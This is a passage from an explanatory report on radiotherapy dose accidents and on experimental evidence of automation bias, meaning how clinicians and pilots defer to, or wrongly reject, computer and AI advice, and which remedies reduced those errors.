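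The Royal College of Radiologists advises departments to review old checks when they introduce new technology, because unnecessary steps distract people from the ones that still matter. Drawing on Épinal, Ortiz and colleagues instead emphasise that when a check stops working, the department should adapt it or design another before dropping it. Épinal clearly supports their view, because both checks were still necessary and had only become inconvenient.

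Between May 2004 and August 2005, at least 23 patients received 20% to 35% more than the intended dose. By September 2006, four had died as a result, and at least ten had severe complications, including intense pain and fistulas (abnormal openings between organs). Ortiz and colleagues do not say how the hospital discovered the mistake. The hospital told the regional authorities within about a month, but the national authorities did not learn of it for a year.

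The same hospital had a second error that began earlier. Staff took two images a day to check the position of each prostate patient, using an early type of imaging panel that needed a long exposure. Each day's images added 0.15 to 0.20 Gy, which staff did not count. They did subtract the dose from the weekly images of the treatment beams, so they knew that imaging adds dose, but apparently not how much the daily images added. From 2001 to 2006, 397 patients received a dose 8% to 10% higher than intended as a result, including everyone in the wedge accident.

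In Britain, an error with dynamic wedges led to underdoses instead of overdoses. At one centre, 132 patients received too little radiation because staff misunderstood what the wedge factor meant when the prescription point was away from the middle of the beam. The Royal College of Radiologists counts 20 patients whose dose was 5% to 10% too low and five whose dose was more than 10% too low.

Bad input can also be an imaging setting rather than a dose. At another clinic, someone left an MRI scanner set to "feet first" for a patient who went in head first. The scanner swapped left and right in the images, so the clinic planned and delivered a high dose to the healthy side of the patient's brain.

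### A detector too big for the beam

In April 2006 a physicist at a hospital in Toulouse prepared a new machine for stereotactic treatment, which aims very narrow beams at small targets, often in the brain. The machine's thin metal leaves could shape a beam as small as 6 by 6 mm. A planning system needs measurements of how much dose such a beam delivers, and the physicist took them using an ionisation chamber with a volume of 0.6 cubic centimetres. A cube of that volume would be more than 8 mm across, which is wider than the smallest beam.

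When part of a detector sits outside a small beam, the detector averages the dose in the beam with the much lower dose around it, so the reading is too low. Staff then enter that reading into the planning system as the beam's strength. If the reading is half the true dose, the system calculates twice as many monitor units as needed for every patient treated with a beam that small.

Nothing on the screen could have alerted the planners, because the program's arithmetic was right and its dose maps showed the dose they wanted. The missing check was to repeat the physicist's measurements with other equipment before treating the first patient. Ortiz and colleagues suggest inviting a physicist from another hospital to do this.

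The manufacturer found the error when it compared calibration files from its European customers, and told the hospital in April 2007. By then 172 patients had received stereotactic treatment on the machine, 145 of them with the thin leaves. The largest overdose was about 200%. For most patients the effect was small, but some received more than healthy tissue is supposed to tolerate. The 27 patients treated through fixed conical collimators received correct doses because those beams had separate data.

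CoxHealth, a hospital in Springfield, Missouri, announced a very similar accident in 2010. Its physicist had measured the small beams with an unsuitable detector in 2004, and over five years 76 patients received about 50% too much radiation. The hospital discovered the error only when another physicist trained on the equipment.

Older machines were also vulnerable to such errors. Holmberg describes a hospital in Costa Rica where, after the cobalt source was replaced, the physicist read a time of 0.3 minutes as 30 seconds instead of 18. Every treatment time based on that calibration was about 66% too long. A quick comparison with the old times would have shown that something was wrong, because a fresh source should need shorter treatments.

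Small errors of this kind can be very hard to notice. At an Australian centre, one wrong beam measurement in July 2004 went into the planning system and lowered doses by up to 5% for two years. According to a journal notice, *News and Events*, an independent review concluded that the vast majority of patients would come to no harm, but that a few in three tumour groups might have been harmed.

### Instructions that went missing

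The March 2005 accident at St Vincent's Hospital in New York comes closest to what most people imagine as a computer-caused overdose. The patient had throat cancer and was having intensity-modulated radiotherapy, in which metal leaves move during treatment. The leaves block so much of the beam at any moment that the machine has to run for many more monitor units than it would with the field open.

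Staff tested the first plan on the machine, as the hospital's rules required, and the first four sessions went correctly. A doctor then asked for less dose to some nearby organs. A planner copied the plan, recalculated it and pressed "Save all". The program began saving three items in order: the intensity pattern, a reference image and the instructions for moving the leaves. It stalled on the image. An error message appeared with an option to save the changes before the program closed. The planner chose "Yes", which started a second save that got stuck behind the first. The planner then apparently forced the program to shut down. By then, the program had saved the intensity pattern to the database but not the leaf instructions.

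Within seconds, the planner opened the plan on another workstation. The program calculated a dose map from the saved intensity pattern and let the planner save it, even though the plan no longer contained instructions for the leaves. The error was visible in the planning system and on the console in the treatment area, where the drawing of the beam lacked the shape of the leaves. The leaves also did not move.

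The hospital's rules called for a physicist to review the revised plan and for a new test on the machine before treatment. It is unclear whether a physicist reviewed the plan. The patient had three sessions with the field wide open, receiving 13 Gy to the head and neck each time, 39 Gy in total. Staff ran the test only after the third session, and it immediately revealed the missing leaves.

In a similar case in Auckland in 2014, a wedge disappeared from a plan, and nobody knows how. The Health and Disability Commissioner's inquiry report, *Auckland Radiation Oncology Limited* (2017), covers one man whose prostate cancer had spread to his spine. His oncologist prescribed 30 Gy in 10 sessions. The plan used four beams: one from the front with 85 monitor units, one from the back with 100, and two slanting ones from behind with 330 each. All the units from each slanting beam were meant to pass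 through a steep wedge.

The plan was correct in the planning system. Between export and treatment, the wedge units disappeared from the delivery system for both slanting beams, and the machine gave their full 330 units without the wedges. The clinic thought someone had probably deleted the entries by accident. Its outside reviewers agreed this seemed likely but did not rule out a technical fault, because a person would have had to make the same slip twice. The delivery system could record manual changes, but the clinic had not switched that setting on, and the Commissioner made no finding on whether the cause was human or technical.

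A senior planner and a second radiation therapist both signed that they had compared the wedge units in the two systems. Either they missed the difference or it appeared afterwards. A third therapist did the last check before treatment, using a checklist that covered consent, total dose, treatment site and number of sessions. It left out monitor units because the computer had transferred them and staff "did not imagine a scenario" in which they could change. On the first day of treatment, staff also measured the dose with a diode on the patient's skin. It read 1.45 Gy against an expected 1.39, within the 7% the clinic allowed, but it measured only the front beam, which was correct and supplied just 85 of the plan's 845 units.

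The patient received 71.4 Gy at the centre of the treated area instead of 30, or 138% too much, and 93.4 Gy at the hottest point instead of 32. In October he had an open wound on his back that would not heal. The following April, after a query from the national accident insurer, a senior planner and a manager opened his plan in the planning system and found nothing wrong. In May his oncologist raised the case at a team meeting, and a physicist opened the same plan and also found nothing wrong, because the plan in that system was correct. A week later the physicist ran the delivery system's version on the machine without a patient and found the error, eight months after the last session. The man could no longer drive or climb stairs, and he died in 2017. The Commissioner did not determine the cause.

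Few of these cases involve faults in the planning software itself. Ortiz and colleagues describe one in which an update stretched the reference images that staff use to line patients up, so a treatment could be off by one or two CT slices. The fault appeared only under certain conditions, so ordinary testing tended to miss it.

The best-known software accidents in radiotherapy involved a treatment machine, the Therac-25, rather than planning software. Its makers reused software from an older and quite different model and relied on it for safety, where other machines had mechanical and electrical locks. Between 1985 and 1987, the Therac-25 sometimes fired an extremely intense electron beam at a patient while the machine's internal parts were in the wrong position. ICRP's *Prevention of Accidental Exposures* counts six such accidents at different hospitals in the United States and Canada, and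 three deaths. The prescriptions and plans were correct, so reviewing or recalculating the plans could not have prevented the accidents.

### Which numbers would have looked wrong

| Accident | Route to the wrong dose | Error | Patients | Comparison that would have exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Staffordshire | Misuse of correct output | 5–35% too low | 1,045 | Planned dose against a measurement in a water tank |
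| Glasgow | Misuse of correct output | 58% too high | 1 | Units per gray against earlier brain and spine plans |
| Épinal (wedges) | Bad input | 20–35% too high | At least 23 | Monitor units against a calculation for the dynamic wedge |
| Toulouse | Wrong beam data | Up to about 200% too high | 145 | Small-beam data against another hospital's |
| Springfield | Wrong beam data | About 50% too high | 76 | Small-beam data against another hospital's |
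| New York | Software failure while saving | 39 Gy in three sessions | 1 | Beam shape on the console against the plan |
| Auckland | Unknown: deletion or software fault | 138% too high | 1 | Wedge units in the delivery system against the plan |

The New York and Auckland errors don't quite fit the four routes, because the computer calculated the right answer and then part of it was lost. They were also the easiest errors to see, because each department had both the correct plan and the faulty settings, and staff could have compared them without any physics.

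Catching the Glasgow error required some experience with a rare treatment, or a fresh calculation by someone who did not start from the junior planner's form. Comparing the form with the computer's printout could have misled the checker. Under the old procedure, the final figure was supposed to be 1.75 times the printed one, so a large difference was normal.

Comparing a plan with those of earlier patients works well for catching a single slip, but it would not have exposed the errors in North Staffordshire, Toulouse and Springfield once they were established, because the earlier patients' plans had the same error. Épinal was worse, because its wrong figures matched years of correct ones from the old technique. Catching these errors required an outside number from a measurement, another hospital's data or a program set up separately. Staff eventually got such a number in North Staffordshire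 and Toulouse, but only by chance, when the North Staffordshire hospital bought a new system and the manufacturer of the Toulouse system compared its customers' files.

Even when a comparison reveals a discrepancy, people may dismiss it. Ortiz and colleagues describe a clinic that bought a device for irradiating the tissue around a tumour during surgery. Its physicists tested two applicators identical in shape and size and found a 20% difference in output when using the manufacturer's calibration files. They told the company's engineer, who thought they had measured wrongly, and the clinic used the files as supplied. When the subject came up again later, at a meeting about other technical matters, the company realised that it had sent the wrong file for one of the applicators. Because the radiation was weak, the extra dose reached only another 1.5 to 2 mm of tissue.

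## What do experiments show about deference to computers?

The physicists who tested the two applicators measured correctly but gave way when an engineer disagreed. Accident reports describe many cases like this, but they cannot show what the same people would have done if nobody had supplied an answer. Experimenters can test this by giving two groups the same task and letting only one group use the computer.

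### Eighty students and an unreliable aid

Skitka tested this with 80 undergraduates, who flew a simplified aircraft on a computer screen. They had to follow a moving target with a joystick and press a button when the aircraft passed certain points on a map or a gauge's pointer entered its red zone. If a student did nothing, the gauge returned to normal after ten seconds. Half the students also had an automated aid that announced each event and told them what to do. The experimenters warned them that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map never were.

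There were 100 events over eight flights. For six of them the aid made no announcement, and the students who had it missed 2.44 of the six on average. Students working without an aid missed only 0.18 of the same six. That is 41% against 3%. (The discussion in the report says that aided students got 65% of these events right, but its own averages give 59%.)

Six other instructions from the aid contradicted the gauges or map. Students followed an average of 3.92 of them. One of the 39 students followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six. These commission errors have no comparison group, because students without the aid had no instructions to follow.

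Over all 100 events, including those where the aid failed, students with the aid still got more right than students without it (about 89 versus 84). Yet the students who used it underestimated it, guessing on average that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. So a low opinion of a system does not necessarily make people check it. The students who made the most errors tended to agree that the aid had let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map.

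Professional pilots also make these errors. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of computerised aircraft in simulated flights with similar traps. When the pilots explained their decisions afterwards, they were likely to "remember" warning signs that they would have expected but that had not appeared. A physicist interviewed after a radiotherapy accident may likewise sincerely recall a check that never happened, which could mislead investigators.

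### Not looking, or looking and not believing

Skitka gave 70 students a written scenario to find out whether people who obey a wrong instruction have ignored the gauges or discounted them. In the scenario, the students hear a loud bang and smell smoke in their two-engine aircraft. The computer reports a fire in engine 1, but the gauges show engine 2 failing. The students had to choose which engine to shut down in 18 versions, each of which stated how often the computer and the gauges were right.

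Participants mostly followed whichever source was more reliable, and overall they did not favour the computer. Scenarios about a car and a nuclear reactor gave the same result, although people also tended to favour whichever source called for action. That may explain some of the errors in the simulated flights, where the aid called for action and the gauges usually implied that none was needed.

Skitka concluded that the students in the simulator had mostly failed to look. This is plausible, but it rests on a very different task, in which nobody had to fly and both readings were on the page. However, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, cite experiments in which some participants gathered all the information they needed and still followed the false advice.

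Parasuraman and Manzey's review explains both kinds of failure in terms of attention. Busy people take their attention away from whatever seems to need it least, which is usually the reliable computer. When the computer turns out to be right, they are encouraged to check it even less next time. People can also look at a figure that contradicts the computer without taking in what it means. According to the review, this happens to experts as well as beginners, and practice alone doesn't prevent it.

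A reviewer of radiotherapy plans is in an extreme version of this position. Suppose one plan in 1,000 contains a serious error and a physicist reviews 1,000 plans a year. If she approves every plan without estimating a dose herself, she will still correctly approve an average of 999 a year. The chance that a year's plans contain no serious error is 37% (0.999^1,000), so she may go a year or two without any sign that she has stopped checking properly.

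Now suppose she does make a quick estimate for every plan, and makes a slip in 2% of them. Her estimate will then differ from the computer's dose on about 20 correct plans and the one bad plan, so the computer will be right in about 20 of 21 disagreements. She gets plenty of practice at finding her own mistakes but almost none at finding the computer's. After a few years, when the computer is wrong, she may well assume that she has misread a table again.

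These figures are invented, but the pattern holds wherever a reviewer's slips are much more common than serious errors in the plans. A diligent reviewer can therefore learn to distrust her own arithmetic, which is a different problem from laziness and probably harder to fix.

### Doctors, pharmacy alerts and mammograms

*Automation bias*, a systematic review of 74 papers selected from nearly 14,000 (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), found that computer advice usually improved doctors' performance overall, but that the research often ignored the new errors the systems introduced. In one error particularly relevant to plan review, a doctor who has already made the right decision reverses it because the computer's advice differs (Goddard, 2012, *Automation bias and prescribing decision support*). Goddard later tested this on general practitioners, who chose drugs for hypothetical patients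 and then saw the computer's advice. Wrong advice led a significant number of them to change a correct answer to an incorrect one, so lack of knowledge cannot explain these errors.

The prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues had a baseline for both kinds of error, which the flight simulator could not provide. In it, 120 Australian medical students in their last two years each prescribed for nine invented patients from a list of medicines, one of which was clearly unsafe for that patient. In some cases the software warned about the unsafe medicine, in others it missed that medicine and warned about a safe one instead, and in the rest it had no warnings. The researchers told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and told them to always check against a drug reference built into the program.

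| Alerts | Missed the unsafe medicine | Left out a safe medicine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 7% |
| Correct | 8% | 5% |
| Wrong | 78% | 64% |

Students therefore withheld a medicine the patient needed in response to nearly two thirds of the false warnings, although they could have checked the warnings against a reference on the same screen. The task was hard enough that the students missed half the errors unaided. Qualified doctors would presumably have done better in every row of the table.

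The students showed automation bias even though they had only one task, whereas many researchers had thought it appears only when people are juggling several. Interrupting them made no difference, nor did lengthening the list from three medicines to eight. Lyell and colleagues suggest that the bias may depend on how hard it is to verify the computer's answer. In a further analysis, Lyell, Coiera and Magrabi measured how much the participants looked things up. Participants checked less when they had alerts, and when the alerts were wrong, those who checked less made more errors. This is a correlation, so weaker students may simply have checked less and made more errors. But it fits Skitka's view that most people go wrong by not looking.

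Radiologists in one experiment graded mammograms less accurately when a suggested grade was wrong, even though the task required them to look at each image. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they appeared. The radiologists saw suggested grades that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that the least experienced radiologists graded 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for those with moderate experience, and 82.3% and 45.5% for the most experienced.

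Even the most experienced readers were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. Suggestions that were wrong 30% of the time should have lost the readers' trust fairly quickly, but apparently they did not. The review warns against applying the percentages directly to practice, since the AI system was imaginary. Grading on such a scale is also partly a matter of judgement, unlike choosing between treatment times of 41 and 79 seconds, so a radiologist torn between two neighbouring grades could reasonably let a second opinion decide.

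Experience does not always protect people as it did here. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, an article for hospital safety staff, describes the evidence as conflicting, and more experienced pilots have proved more prone to omission errors. Experienced people have a better idea of what the answer should be, but they have also spent more years seeing the computer get it right.

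Reported rates of deference are lower in ordinary practice than in the laboratory. Some electrocardiograph machines print an automatic diagnosis on the heart tracing. *Black Box Warning* (Schwartz, Link and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of tracings on which the machine had wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and in 10% the patient received unnecessary drugs. The students accepted false alerts far more often, but the clinicians could read the tracing for themselves and knew the patient.

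Newer AI systems write their advice in fluent prose. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the possibility that confident wording makes automation bias worse, but finds no study that tested this directly. Automation bias still occurs with these newer systems. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which physicians used a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to help with diagnosis. They showed significant automation bias even when the model was wrong.

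### What reduced the errors

The cheapest remedy is to make someone responsible, which hospitals do by requiring a signature. At the institute in Panama, two physicists signed every chart. In the pilot study by Mosier and colleagues, telling pilots that they would be held accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who said they *felt* accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but this came from an analysis done after the experiment, and conscientious people may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. *Check the box!*, a 2023 study of hiring software, reports that in other simulator research people were less biased when experimenters made them responsible for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. The effect may depend on whether people think they have to answer for the result or only for having done the check.

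Skitka's next experiment compared 48 students flying alone with 48 pairs, and the pairs did no better. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events, or 31%. If two people each missed 31% of events independently, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time, so the pairs should have done much better. The co-pilots also had to do a sheet of multiplication problems, which distracted them from checking, but a second checker in a busy department is often distracted too. People also tend to make less effort in groups. Skitka cites an experiment in which people watching for brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone.

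The same experiment tested reminders. Some students saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction from the aid, and some learned in training that they *must* verify each one. Neither measure reduced errors significantly. A reminder that appears every time doesn't show which instruction is wrong, and people presumably stop reading it.

A third group of students learned about automation bias in their training, including the two types of error and how to avoid them. They obeyed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for students with ordinary training. That was about a third fewer and the best result of anything Skitka tried, but they still followed more than 40% of the wrong instructions. They also missed just as many unannounced events as everyone else. This makes sense, because a trained person can become suspicious of a wrong instruction but gets no cue when the aid fails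 to announce an event. To catch those events, they have to keep watching the gauges the whole time.

Letting people see the computer fail seems to work better than telling them that it can. Parasuraman and Manzey's review describes an experiment with a simulated process plant in which some participants saw their decision aid fail a few times during practice. Afterwards they checked its advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. A radiotherapy department could do something similar by slipping an occasional wrong plan into training, or even into routine review before treatment. It is uncertain how long the effect would last, but by the reasoning above it should fade as clinicians see more correct plans and regain their trust in the computer.

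Goddard and colleagues also list changes to the display that may help, such as showing how confident the system is in each answer, or presenting information rather than a recommendation. The engine scenario supports this indirectly, because students who could see both readings and knew how reliable each source was chose sensibly. But a confidence figure is useful only if it falls when the answer is wrong. Multidata's program could not detect the error that the two loops caused, so it would have reported the same confidence for 79 seconds as for 41. Explanations have a similar weakness, and if fluent wording does increase people's trust, a well-written explanation of a wrong answer could do more harm than the number alone.

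### Is it irrational to follow a computer that is usually right?

There is a good case that much of this behaviour is sensible. Checking takes time, the computer is usually better at the task than the person, and people who rely on it make fewer mistakes overall. Skitka's aided students got more events right, and the prescribing experiment makes the point even more strongly. Suppose that the alerts catch a share *p* of the real errors. Students miss 8.3% of errors when the alert is correct, 77.8% when it fails and 49.1% with no alerts, so the alerts break even when

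8.3*p* + 77.8(1 − *p*) = 49.1

which gives *p* = 0.41. Alerts that caught only half of all dangerous prescriptions would therefore still leave fewer errors than no alerts at all, however badly the students behaved when the alerts failed. (This ignores the safe medicines that false warnings led them to withhold.)

But this calculation treats every error as equally bad. A pharmacist had rated one of the nine planted errors as potentially lethal, five as serious and three as significant. If an alert system caught the other eight errors but missed the potentially lethal one, its average would still look excellent.

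Average accuracy is an even worse guide to harm in plan review. If the physicist with 1,000 plans and one serious error accepts every plan, she is right 99.9% of the time. If she makes her own estimates and overrules the computer whenever they disagree, her slips reduce her accuracy to about 98%. She therefore scores higher on average accuracy if she stops checking, even though she would miss the serious error.

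Her third choice is to repeat the estimate when it disagrees and hold the plan until she knows why. If an estimate takes five minutes, 1,000 of them take about 83 hours a year, and repeating the 21 that disagree adds less than two hours. A department can reasonably ask whether that is the best use of 85 hours of a physicist's time. The answer depends on how much harm an undetected error would do, and it may harm more than one patient. In Panama the physicists used the same faulty method for 28 people, so catching the first error would have protected the other 27.

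Deferring to the computer is therefore generally reasonable, but dangerous in the few cases where it matters most. Telling staff to trust the computer less is poor advice, because a planner who trusted it less on everything would make more mistakes, as the students without an aid did. Reviewers need an easy way to tell when a particular number deserves suspicion.

### From gauges to monitor units

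In nearly all of these experiments, the participants could easily have found the right answer. They could see whether the gauge was in the red zone, or open the drug reference with a click. To check a monitor-unit figure, someone has to calculate a second one, and for the most complex plans nobody can do that by hand. If people defer to computers because checking takes effort, as Lyell and colleagues suspect, reviewers of complex plans should be more inclined to accept the computer's answer than the students were.

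The prescribing experiment comes closest to dose checking, because some of its planted errors were wrong doses. Students missed a wrong dose 55 times without alerts, 9 times with correct alerts and 72 times when the alerts failed. For wrong drugs, the figures were 57, 7 and 116. Faulty alerts seem to have caused fewer extra misses for wrong doses than for wrong drugs, although the experiment was not designed to compare the two. This finding may not apply to radiotherapy, because a drug has a published dose range that applies to most adults, whereas the right monitor units vary with the patient and the machine.

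Other differences favour the radiotherapy staff. The student pilots had ten seconds to react while steering with the other hand, whereas a physicist can usually set a plan aside and return to it. Physicists are also specialists, and their mistakes hurt real people. But Skitka's aid failed 12 times in little more than an hour, and the mammography suggestions were wrong 12 times in 40, so participants had far more chances to learn to distrust the computer than a reviewer who sees one serious error a year. Because these differences have opposite effects, the 65% error rate in the simulator can't be converted into a rate for plan review. Studies that plant errors in real treatment plans give a more direct estimate.

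Some evidence also casts doubt on whether people defer to computers in particular. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* describes three studies by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc in which participants made decisions about teachers with the help of a numeric prediction. Participants were no more likely to follow the prediction when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from a human expert, and in the third study, whose participants were civil servants, they were less likely to. This doesn't contradict the flight experiments, which compared an aid with no aid and never with a human adviser. But it suggests that people may accept a number because it looks authoritative, whether a person or a computer produced it. In the radiotherapy cases, too, some of the information came from people: the Glasgow checker was reading a colleague's form, and a physicist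 had told the North Staffordshire technologists that their correction was necessary.

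## Was trust in the computer really the cause?

If people defer to an authoritative number whoever produces it, then "they trusted the computer" may be the wrong explanation for some of these accidents. It is right only if staff had other evidence within reach, gave the computer's figure more weight than that evidence, and would have doubted the same figure more if a colleague had worked it out. If they would have trusted a colleague's figure just as much, the problem is trust in general rather than trust in computers.

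### Panama, Auckland and Glasgow

Staff in Panama had plenty of other evidence to weigh against the computer's figure, in the patients' own charts and in the shorter treatment times of similar patients, but nobody looked at it. The IAEA's team inferred that staff trusted the computer because of what their checks left out. That inference is reasonable, but it doesn't establish what the physicists thought. The department also had some grounds for confidence. When Multidata installed the system in 1993, the institute's physicists compared its treatment times for typical cases with hand calculations, and its dose maps with those from another planning system at a private clinic.

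One detail hints that staff would have doubted a colleague's figure more than the computer's. Two physicists checked every number that a person had copied onto a chart, but neither checked the number the computer had calculated. Automation bias would produce that pattern, but so would checks designed only to catch copying mistakes.

The IAEA's report expressly does not address responsibility, so the physicists' own account has to come from journalists. In eWeek's *Can Software Kill?*, the physicist Olivia Saldaña recalls that after she found a way to enter five blocks, "I thought I was home free". A blog's copy of the same investigation, *why software quality matters* (2004), adds that the physicists admitted they did not always verify the program's results. They faced prison and had no reason to invent this, but the admission doesn't show whether they skipped the check out of trust, haste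 or habit.

The missing wedges in Auckland come closer to a clear case of trust in the computer causing an error, because staff could have compared the wrong settings with the correct plan. The clinic's final checklist omitted monitor units because a computer had transferred them, which implies that the clinic would have wanted them checked if someone had copied them by hand. That is better evidence of special trust in computers than anything from Panama. But the wedge entries may have disappeared only after two people had signed for them, in which case there was no error for those two to notice when they signed.

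The Glasgow error doesn't fit automation bias, because the checker accepted a colleague's mistake, not the computer's. It is not known why the checker missed it. The Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors in legal cases, pointed out that conditions at the centre resembled those that a psychological theory links to checking errors. According to Toft and Gooderham's *Involuntary automaticity*, the Scottish Executive replied that the inspectors' report "avoids speculation on psychological factors".

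Some people think the errors can be explained without psychology. Epstein (2010), in *Resilience Needed, or Just Good Old Testing?*, blames the centre for apparently not testing its upgraded system before using it on patients, and says the system failed four of the five times staff used it for this type of treatment. At that failure rate, the process that kept producing wrong forms matters much more than the checker's state of mind on one occasion.

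### What accident reports leave out

Accident investigators already know that 79 seconds should have been 41, so every long treatment time on the charts looks to them like a missed warning. But a technologist treating 70 or 80 people a day, with different cancers and different beams, saw times vary for many good reasons.

They also have nothing to compare the accident with. A department that never checks its planning system's figures will have a perfect record as long as the figures are right, and nobody will investigate it. The institute in Panama had used its system for seven years before August 2000, apparently without checking each patient's treatment time by hand. The new way of tracing blocks, rather than unquestioning trust, therefore explains why the overdoses began when they did, though trust helps to explain why they went on for seven months.

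Accident reports cover only the errors that staff didn't catch before treatment. *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment delivery*, a doctoral thesis (Gilbert, 2015), cites a World Health Organization review that also covers near misses, which staff did catch before treatment. The review includes 3,125 errors from 1976 to 2007 and 4,616 near misses from 1992 to 2007.

| Where the mistake arose | Share of errors | Share of near misses |
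|---|---|---|
| Planning | 55% | 9% |
| Transfer of information | 9% | 38% |
| Treatment delivery | 10% | 18% |

Departments seem to be good at catching copying mistakes but bad at catching planning mistakes, as one would expect if most checks resembled those in Panama. The comparison is rough, because the collections cover different years and sources, and one repeated planning mistake can affect a thousand patients. It also doesn't show why people missed the planning mistakes.

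Britain now routinely collects reports of radiotherapy errors and near misses. Of the 22,113 reports in *safer radiotherapy biennial RTE analysis and learning report 8*, 97.5% described events that had little or no effect on the patient. In some of these, someone must have rightly rejected a computer's figure, but nobody investigates such cases in as much detail as accidents.

### Edinburgh, where the computer was right

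In September 2015 the Edinburgh Cancer Centre gave a patient twice the prescribed dose after staff rejected a correct warning from a computer. The Scottish Government's inspector, Arthur Johnston, reconstructed the case in unusual detail.

The patient had multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, and a collapsed vertebra in the neck was causing pain and disability. The centre usually treated this part of the spine with one beam from behind. The oncologist was concerned that this beam would damage tissue in the mouth as it left the body, so the patient was to have two beams, one from each side of the neck. The prescription was 20 Gy in five daily sessions, or 400 cGy a day, with 200 cGy from each beam.

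Radiographers worked out the monitor units for simple treatments like this by hand. The target was 5.5 cm deep, where 82.6% of the dose at the skin remains, and the machine delivered 0.983 cGy to the skin per monitor unit. Over the whole course each beam had to supply 1,000 cGy, so the correct calculation for each side was:

1,000 ÷ 0.826 ÷ 0.983 = 1,232 monitor units, or 246 per session

The centre's written method gave the same answer in a less obvious way. It kept the full 2,000 cGy and doubled the percentage to 165.2% to account for the two beams. The first radiographer forgot to double it and divided 2,000 by 0.826 instead of 1.652, which gave 2,464 monitor units for each side, or 493 per session.

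A second radiographer then did the same calculation at another desk, without discussing it, and made the same mistake. Both men thought the calculation too simple to need the written procedure, but they rarely did it, according to the Scottish Government report. From 2012 to 2015 the centre planned 181 treatments of this part of the spine. Of these, 121 used only one beam, so there was nothing to double, and only 53 were of the same kind as this one. The first radiographer estimated that he had done about five in four years, and the second between three and eight.

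The centre once had a better second check. Until autumn 2013, its staff used two in-house computer programs for calculating and checking. Scottish Government investigators found that radiographers were then told by memo to do both calculations from the data tables, because of doubts about whether one of the programs suited the new accelerators. After that, the second calculation could repeat the first one's mistake.

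The next check was RadCalc, a commercial program that calculates the monitor units independently. A third radiographer entered the prescription correctly, along with the 493 units from the hand calculation. The two figures were supposed to agree within 2.5%, but RadCalc's was about half the radiographers'. A fourth radiographer tried to work out what was wrong with RadCalc and couldn't, so they called in a physicist, but nobody rechecked the hand calculation.

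RadCalc's screen had an entry for the dose intended from each beam, which should have been 200 cGy. Someone changed it to 400 cGy for both beams. The program then gave 488 monitor units, about 1% below the radiographers' 493, and the staff apparently took this as confirmation that their figure was right. It is unclear who made the change. The third and fourth radiographers accepted that they might have done it but could not remember doing so, and the physicist was fairly certain that he had not.

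The physicist may have made an honest mistake. The centre's instructions told users to "enter the prescribed dose per fraction", which anyone could take to mean the full 400 cGy, as the appendix to the Scottish Government report shows. The centre had rewritten these instructions in February without retraining anyone. The physicist began with his own method, realised that it no longer matched the instructions, and switched to following them.

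The new entries should have triggered an alert that the beams together exceeded the prescribed dose by 100%. The physicist said this alert sometimes appeared in plans with several reference points, so "it didn't ring alarm bells". It disappeared whenever the user moved to another screen. A second screen showed 200% where it should have shown 100%, and nobody noticed that either.

The treatment radiographers might have noticed that 493 was high, but the patient's condition made positioning difficult, and they were probably concentrating on that and on the daily images. They delivered all five sessions, so the patient received 40 Gy instead of 20 Gy. Staff found the error 11 days after the last session, while completing the paperwork. If the neck responds as the Panama investigators assumed for the bowel, 40 Gy in five sessions is equivalent to 88 Gy in sessions of 2 Gy, and the prescribed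 course is equivalent to 28 Gy.

Nobody believed RadCalc because radiographers at the centre thought it worked badly for this kind of treatment. The first radiographer said it "gets muddled up" and that "you have to make the RadCalc fit the calculation". They were right about the procedure. The manufacturer said the program was well suited to these treatments, but that the centre was using it in a roundabout way that made mistakes more likely. The staff could follow the steps without understanding what the entries meant, so they could not tell whether a warning was real or caused by their own typing mistake.

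They also had two matching hand calculations against one program. The second calculation added much less support than it seemed to, because both radiographers used the same method and could forget the same step. If their mistakes were independent and each made one in every 50 calculations, both would be wrong only once in 2,500 calculations, and they would get the same wrong answer even less often. Siding with the radiographers would make sense at those odds.

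This counts as under-reliance. Yet the same people who rejected RadCalc's first answer accepted its second, although they had the same doubts about the program. The second answer matched what they already thought. If people will adjust a check until it passes, a pass is no evidence that the dose is correct.

### Rival explanations

Confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and accept evidence that fits what one already believes, explains what happened in Edinburgh better than any attitude to computers does. The staff examined RadCalc's inputs closely while its results disagreed with them, and stopped as soon as the results agreed. The bias is harder to identify in Panama. The physicists who reviewed the charts in November 2000 may have expected them to be in order, but the investigators recorded only that the physicists found no errors.

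Toft and Mascie-Taylor, who studied the checks that two radiographers make aloud before switching on the beam, offer a different theory. They argue that people who repeat such a check many times a day, under pressure, can stop really taking in what they read while sincerely believing that they are concentrating. They call this involuntary automaticity. Their example seems to be the British patient who had 14 sessions without a planned wedge. According to Toft and Gooderham, twelve radiographers, working in changing pairs, read a screen that listed the wedge as "OUT" when it should have been "IN", and none of them noticed the error.

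Fourteen sessions with two people each gave 28 chances to notice the word. Even if each person had a 90% chance of missing it each time, independently of everyone else, it would go unnoticed all 28 times only about 5% of the time. So something probably affected all of them, but it could have been a poor screen just as easily as a habit of mind. There is also a selection effect, because nobody would have written about the case if someone had noticed the word on the first day.

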